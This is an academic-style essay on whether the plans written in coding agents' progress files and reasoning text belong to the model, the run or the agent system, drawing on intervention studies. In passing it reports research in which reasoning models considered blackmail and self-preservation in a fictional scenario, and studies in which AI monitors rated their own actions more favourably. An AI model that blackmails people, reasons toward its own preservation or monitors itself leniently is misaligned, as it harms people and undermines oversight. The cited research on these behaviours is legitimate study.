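Otto had beliefs and desires before he had a notebook, but it is disputed whether a language model has any by itself. Buckner argues in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* that pure language models are far from being agents because they lack lasting goals, memories that carry over between sessions, and the ability to keep a multi-step plan stable. A new prompt can immediately make them reverse their apparent opinions and feelings. Buckner says this describes GPT-3 and similar models, but perhaps not later ones. He would use a language model as one component of a larger system, which is close to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's comparison of the model to the cerebral cortex.

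If he is right, a progress file helps to create a planner, by supplying some of the memory and stability that the model lacks, rather than extending one that already exists. The parity principle is then harder to apply, because we have to consider what we would say if a process happened in the head, and there is no agreement on which part of an agent system corresponds to the head. Rupert's view also has a problem, since a tool needs someone to use it. If the model isn't an agent, the file would have to be a tool of the user or of some larger system.

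The comparison with Otto works better if models have beliefs and intentions of their own, as Goldstein and Levinstein think they might. Even so, Otto already has a lifetime of interests when he opens the notebook. The second run of the repair starts with general knowledge from training, but nearly all its information about this job comes from the file and its instructions.

### Reasoning text as inner speech

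Reasoning text may be more like talking to oneself than like a notebook. The psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky noticed that young children talk to themselves when alone. Piaget thought this was an immature form of conversation that children outgrow. Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and gradually turned into muttering and then silent inner speech. A child learning to tie shoelaces, for example, may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears to remember the order of the movements. Buckner also cites an experiment in which adults had to keep repeating sentences while working out which way they were facing. They did worse when the task required combining geometric information with other cues, which suggests that they normally use language to combine the two.

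Buckner proposes that a whole language model could serve as the inner speech of a larger system. One of his examples is Google's Inner Monologue robot, in which separate modules add sentences to the language model's prompt, describing the scene and reporting whether each action succeeded. When researchers made a block too heavy to lift and told the system why it had failed, the language model proposed finding a lighter block.

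Within a single run, reasoning text has a similar role, because the model that writes it also continues from it. The false starts that made reasoning text a poor match for Otto's notebook are normal in inner speech, since people often try out thoughts and then reject them. A plan in reasoning text could therefore be part of the run's thinking even if Rupert is right about notebooks.

Adams and Aizawa might object that the words still have conventional meanings. But they also say that a diagram on paper gets its meaning from convention, while a mental image of the same diagram may get its meaning in some other way. The same distinction could apply to the words of reasoning text and the activations that the network computes from them.

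Reasoning text is much less private than inner speech, since people can remove or rewrite it before the model continues. A model may also depend on it more than people depend on inner speech, since the network may be unable to carry out long chains of steps without it.

The comparison doesn't carry over to the progress file. The second run didn't produce that text as part of its own reasoning, so for that run the file is more like a note from a colleague. The file could play the role of Otto's notebook only for something that lasts through both runs, such as the agent system.

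## What causal evidence shows about who is planning

Experiments might seem to offer a way round the dispute about notebooks and tools. Suppose someone changes "slashes" to "dots" in the progress file, and the second run of the date-parser repair then patches the code for dots. The file directed the work, and it is part of the agent system, so it is tempting to conclude that the agent system did the planning. The argument goes like this:

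1. A planner has an explicit plan that guides its actions by its content.
2. Editing the written plan changes the agent's actions in line with the new content.
3. The written plan is outside the model's weights and inside the agent system.
4. So the agent system is the planner.

### What the argument needs

If having such a plan is only necessary for being a planner, the conclusion doesn't follow, just as having a driving licence doesn't make someone a taxi driver. Having such a plan would have to be sufficient, but then the programmable thermostat would also count as a planner. The argument therefore also has to show that the system selects and revises its plans, and changing the text and observing what happens next is not enough to establish either.

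The grid-world and household studies support the claim about editing, but only for single choices, not for a plan file in the middle of a long job.

Whether a written plan is outside the run depends on which text we mean. A progress file is outside every run until a run opens it. Reasoning text, like the file, is outside the model's weights, but it is inside the run that writes it. For reasoning text, then, the argument from location supports attributing the plan to the run at least as well as to the agent system. The progress file is inside the agent system by definition, so pointing this out doesn't answer someone who thinks the file is only a tool.

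The conclusion also assumes that there is only one planner, but a building firm and its chief engineer can both plan to finish a bridge by June.

### Five objections

A user who types "patch the code for dots" would also change what the agent patches, and we would normally call that the user's plan. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) shows how similar the effects of instructions and written reasoning can be. The study used a robot-control model that receives an instruction and writes reasoning before it moves. The researchers replaced one named thing with another, making the same swap in the instruction and in the reasoning. Inserting correct reasoning when the instruction was wrong recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success, and corrupting the reasoning when the instruction was right lowered success by 20.8 points.

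A defender of the argument can reply that an order and a plan differ in where they come from and in what happens when they fail. The user asked for correct dates, and the agent chose to write a failing test as a way of getting them. If the test proved impossible to write, the agent could replace that step without asking the user to change the request. This is a good reply, but it relies on the agent having chosen the step and being able to revise it, so the editing experiment is no longer enough to support the argument by itself.

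Another objection is that the model wrote the file and later reads it back, so the planner may be the model acting over time, with the file as its scrap paper. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) provide some support for this in *Computation, Not Memory*. Their agent has to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. It is sometimes told that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked, so it has to work that out from earlier events. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file involved a locked one. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was about 2%. Most of that benefit came from reasoning afresh, since keeping its earlier reasoning in the context made a difference of only half a percentage point, which could be chance.

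However, that agent always had the full record of events in its context. The second run of the date-parser repair lacks that record, so it depends on the file for the remaining steps. "The model acting over time" has no plan between the runs unless it includes the file, and if it does, it is hardly different from the agent system. The objection is stronger within a single run, where the context already holds the text. Even there, stored reasoning can matter in longer tasks. When Mouseli and Moayedi doubled the episodes to sixteen turns, keeping the stored reasoning cut the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

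A third difficulty is that a process can depend on a part without taking place there. Unplugging a computer stops it from adding, but the addition doesn't happen in the plug. Editing a plan is more informative, because an edit can change the agent's behavior in a specific way, while unplugging a computer only stops it. If someone alters a road map, a driver may take a different road, but the driver still chooses the route. Similarly, an edit with a predictable result shows that the file carries the plan, but not that the steps are compared and chosen there.

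The agent system can still count as a planner despite this objection, because it contains both the file and the model that chose the steps. But this depends partly on what the model does, and the editing experiment gives no evidence about that. The relevant information also isn't always in one place inside the network. Mouseli and Moayedi copied internal activity between two versions of a history to find out which positions in the context carried information about whether a file was locked. The words of the question carried most of the effect when they asked the model about the lock, but the earlier history mattered much more when the model chose a command.

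Deleting a plan may also change nothing because the agent has a copy, which may be in other text. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario that gave them the chance to blackmail someone. They removed a sentence from the reasoning, let the model continue, and intervened again whenever the same idea came back. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts and had almost no effect on the decision. Critical planning statements were harder to remove, but removing them completely had a large effect. Deleting such a statement only once could easily have made it seem unimportant.

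A model's weights may also hold something like a copy of a written plan. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, gave 500 bug reports to a coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, running in Claude Code. Writing a plan first raised its success rate from 42.8% to 48.2%. They then trained it on only the planning stages of 576 successful repairs by another model. After that, it fixed 53.8% of the bugs without a written plan and 53.2% with one. Removing the written plan no longer lowered the model's success rate, even though training on plans had raised it. The model presumably learned a general way of working rather than a plan for any particular bug, so this is not evidence of an explicit plan inside the network.

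In both cases, replacing the plan with a contrary one is a better test than deleting it, because the agent's next action shows whether it follows the file or the copy.

The last objection is that a good planner should sometimes ignore what it reads. In the household tasks described earlier, training made the model much less likely to follow a wrong rationale that researchers had planted. Liu and colleagues found that the retrained model also made better decisions by itself, completing an average of 62% of tasks compared with 50% for the original, although results varied by several points between repetitions.

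An agent's notes can also influence it more than they should. Mouseli and Moayedi looked at 75 cases in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked and a later event then locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 cases when its notes were removed and in 31 when they were kept.

Researchers can answer this objection by comparing how often an agent follows edits that suit the task with how often it follows edits that don't. An agent that follows both is obedient, one that follows neither isn't using the text, and one that follows only the suitable edits is using the plan with some judgement. Mouseli and Moayedi calculated a similar measure of how the agent's moves changed when a new event made its note wrong. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean the moves changed in the right direction. Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 without fresh reasoning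 and 0.33 with it.

The judgement about whether to follow an instruction can come from outside the model. In the experiment with action codes described earlier, Jia added a small program that checked whether the field in the context belonged to the current case and deferred the action if it didn't. The rate at which gpt-5.4-mini followed a field from the wrong case fell from 95.8% to 3.3%, with no change to the model. Testing only the model would miss that the whole system rejects most of these instructions. This is some of the best evidence for treating the agent system as a unit, although checking which case a field belongs to is much simpler than planning.

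### Four combinations of written and latent plans

The verdict also depends on what happens inside the network and on which criterion we use. Suppose that in all four cases the agent repairs the date parser and copes when something goes wrong. The cases differ in whether the agent's actions change to match sensible edits to the written plan, and in whether researchers find a latent plan in the network's activations. In the table, "model" means the model at work in one run. The architectural verdicts assume that any plan also meets the requirements of selection and revision.

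| Written plan | Latent plan | Model, behavioural | System, behavioural | Model, architectural | System, architectural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | Found | Probably a planner, but test it without the written plan | Planner | Planner, with a plan of its own | Planner, with the written plan as well |
| Effective | Not found | Open until someone tests it without the written plan | Planner | Not shown to be a planner | Planner, with the written plan |
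| Not effective | Found | Planner | Planner | Planner, with a plan of its own | Planner only because it contains the model |
| Not effective | Not found | Planner | Planner | Not shown to be a planner | Not shown to be a planner |

*Effective text and a latent plan.* Before the first run writes its list, its internal activity already represents writing a test and then patching the code. Suppressing the part that represents the test changes the list. Later, editing the progress file changes what the second run patches. The first run therefore had its own plan before writing it down, while the second run got its plan from the file.

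*Effective text and no latent plan found.* The model works out the steps only as it writes them, and the second run follows whatever plan is in the file. The case for attributing the plan to the whole agent system is strongest here. On a behavioural test, whether the model itself counts as planning depends on whether the second run can work out the repair again from the bug report without the file.

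*Ineffective text and a latent plan.* The progress file has been edited to specify dots, but the second run patches the code for slashes, as its internal activity has indicated since it read the bug report. The run also ignores sensible edits, so it isn't ignoring this one just because it's bad. In this case, the progress file is only a record for the user.

When the written plan doesn't affect what the agent does and researchers find no latent plan, an error message or a failing test prompts each step, much as the arrangement of ice cubes prompts Pengi's next kick. The agent plans by the behavioural criterion but apparently not by the architectural one, though researchers may have missed a latent plan.

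The behavioural verdict on the agent system is the same in every row, so editing the file doesn't help someone who uses only the behavioural criterion decide whether the system plans. The edits matter to people who require a plan that the system consults.

Researchers can't yet reliably place a coding agent in this table, because most of the latent plans they have found are for single words. The same model may belong in different rows for different tasks. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) looked for latent planning in Gemma-2-2B, a small model, as it wrote short programs. The model planned on some problems and improvised on others, with no clear pattern. It sometimes planned towards a wrong answer.

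### Exchanging models and files

If the plan belongs to the agent system because it is in the file, it should survive a change of model. Liu and colleagues came close to testing this in their SWE-agent study, where they gave the same developer-written plans to four models. In one version, the agent was supposed to run the project's existing tests before doing anything else. GPT-5 mini did so, but Devstral-small looked through the code first and ran the tests afterwards, so the plan only partly survived the change of model.

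Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) swapped models more systematically in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*. One model wrote a plan from the task and a screenshot of the first web page, and the same model or a different one carried it out. They used 158 web tasks that agents without a planning step had failed in all 25 attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each pair solved at least once in five attempts when the plan was a list of subgoals.

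| Model that acts | Plan by GPT-4.1-mini | Plan by Qwen-2.5-VL | Plan by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 5.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7 | 8.9 | 5.7 |

The average rate ranges from 3.6% to 8.4% depending on which model acts, but only from 5.3% to 7.0% depending on which model plans. All three models solved the fewest tasks with their own plans, but one percentage point is fewer than two tasks, so this doesn't mean that models are bad at using their own plans. With its own plans, Qwen-2.5-VL also solved its few tasks far more consistently and had its highest overall success rate. Zambrano and colleagues counted successes rather than steps that matched the plan, so a plan could have helped without the agent following it.

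The opposite test keeps the same model and swaps the plan files. The model's steps should then change with the file. When Thangarajah and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder-30B plans written by other models, it fixed between 49.2% and 57.8% of the bugs, compared with 48.2% using its own. The best plans came from Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the planning model could explore the code for up to 500 turns before writing, so a better plan may have helped by giving the bug's location rather than by setting out better steps.

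Mouseli and Moayedi ran the cleanest exchange of reasoning, and they tracked individual actions. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked at the start, had the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning. In the locked history, Qwen3-8B never moved the file when given the reasoning it had written for that history. When given its reasoning from the unlocked history, it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs, and a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, did so in 41 of 104. When they kept the reasoning the same and changed the history, the decision to move the file changed in at most two pairs.

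They also changed only the reasoning's statements about the lock. This altered the move in just one pair, so the model seems to have followed the reasoning's conclusion about what to do more than its description of the facts. That makes the result more relevant to plans than the transplants in the grid world, where the description and the intention changed together. Swapping the reasoning doesn't redirect every model in every situation, though. In pairs where the lock had changed since the start, it still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B.

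None of these studies exchanged progress files between jobs. Suppose two agents with the same model are repairing date parsers, one that misreads slashes and one that misreads dots, and someone swaps their progress files when the scaffold clears the contexts. If each agent's second run follows the steps in the file it finds, the plan has moved with the file. If each run notices that the file doesn't match the bug report and rewrites the file, the goal came from the user's request and the agent can revise its plan. Experimenters could test whether the model matters too by repeating the swap with a different model in the second run and recording which steps it takes.

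### The same plan from different authors

Comparing a plan the model wrote with a supplied plan in identical words cannot show whose plan it is. A language model responds to the tokens in its context, whoever wrote them, so the second run of the date-parser repair would act the same way if the user had typed an exact copy of the progress file. No experiment on that run's actions could reveal who wrote the file. If ownership of a plan depends on who selected the steps, the evidence has to come from the run that produced them.

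Experimenters can keep the words of a text fixed and vary what surrounds them, such as the label saying whose text it is. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model debate multiple-choice questions, then swapped the text labelled as the model's own previous answer with the text labelled as another agent's. In three open models, labelling a text as the model's own multiplied the odds that the model chose the answer it supported over the rival answer by about 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7. Moving the text to a different position had almost no effect. The texts were arguments for answers rather than plans.

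A label may not be enough in other settings. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten leading models as monitors of code and computer use. The models often rated an action more favourably when the conversation presented it as their own. The bias was strongest for actions they had just produced, and much weaker or absent for actions by people or other models. Since the network has no separate record of authorship, the difference must come from the wording or from how well the action fits the rest of the context.

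Two other studies suggest that fit with the context matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that discouraged blackmail. Sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in another context usually had little effect on the decision, while sentences the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put a word into Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called it an accident. When they also added activity for the same concept to the network before the word, Claude said it had meant the word, but adding the activity after the word did not have this effect. Claude's answer depended on whether the word matched what the network had represented beforehand.

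On the other hand, a model doesn't necessarily treat its own reasoning with more care. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) added a wrong final answer to correct reasoning and found that Qwen 2.5-3B gave the wrong answer 63% of the time when the researchers had supplied the reasoning, and about as often when the model had written the reasoning itself. But the researchers added the wrong answer in both cases, so the test doesn't show whether the model treats its own conclusions differently from ones it is given.

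None of these experiments applied the test to an agent's plan. To do so, researchers could give the second run of the date-parser repair the same progress file under three labels: notes from its earlier session, notes from another agent, or notes from the user. The file would contain one mistake, "dots" where the bug report has "slashes". If the run checked the file against the report less often when the notes were labeled as its own, it would be treating the plan as its own because of the label, regardless of who wrote the plan.
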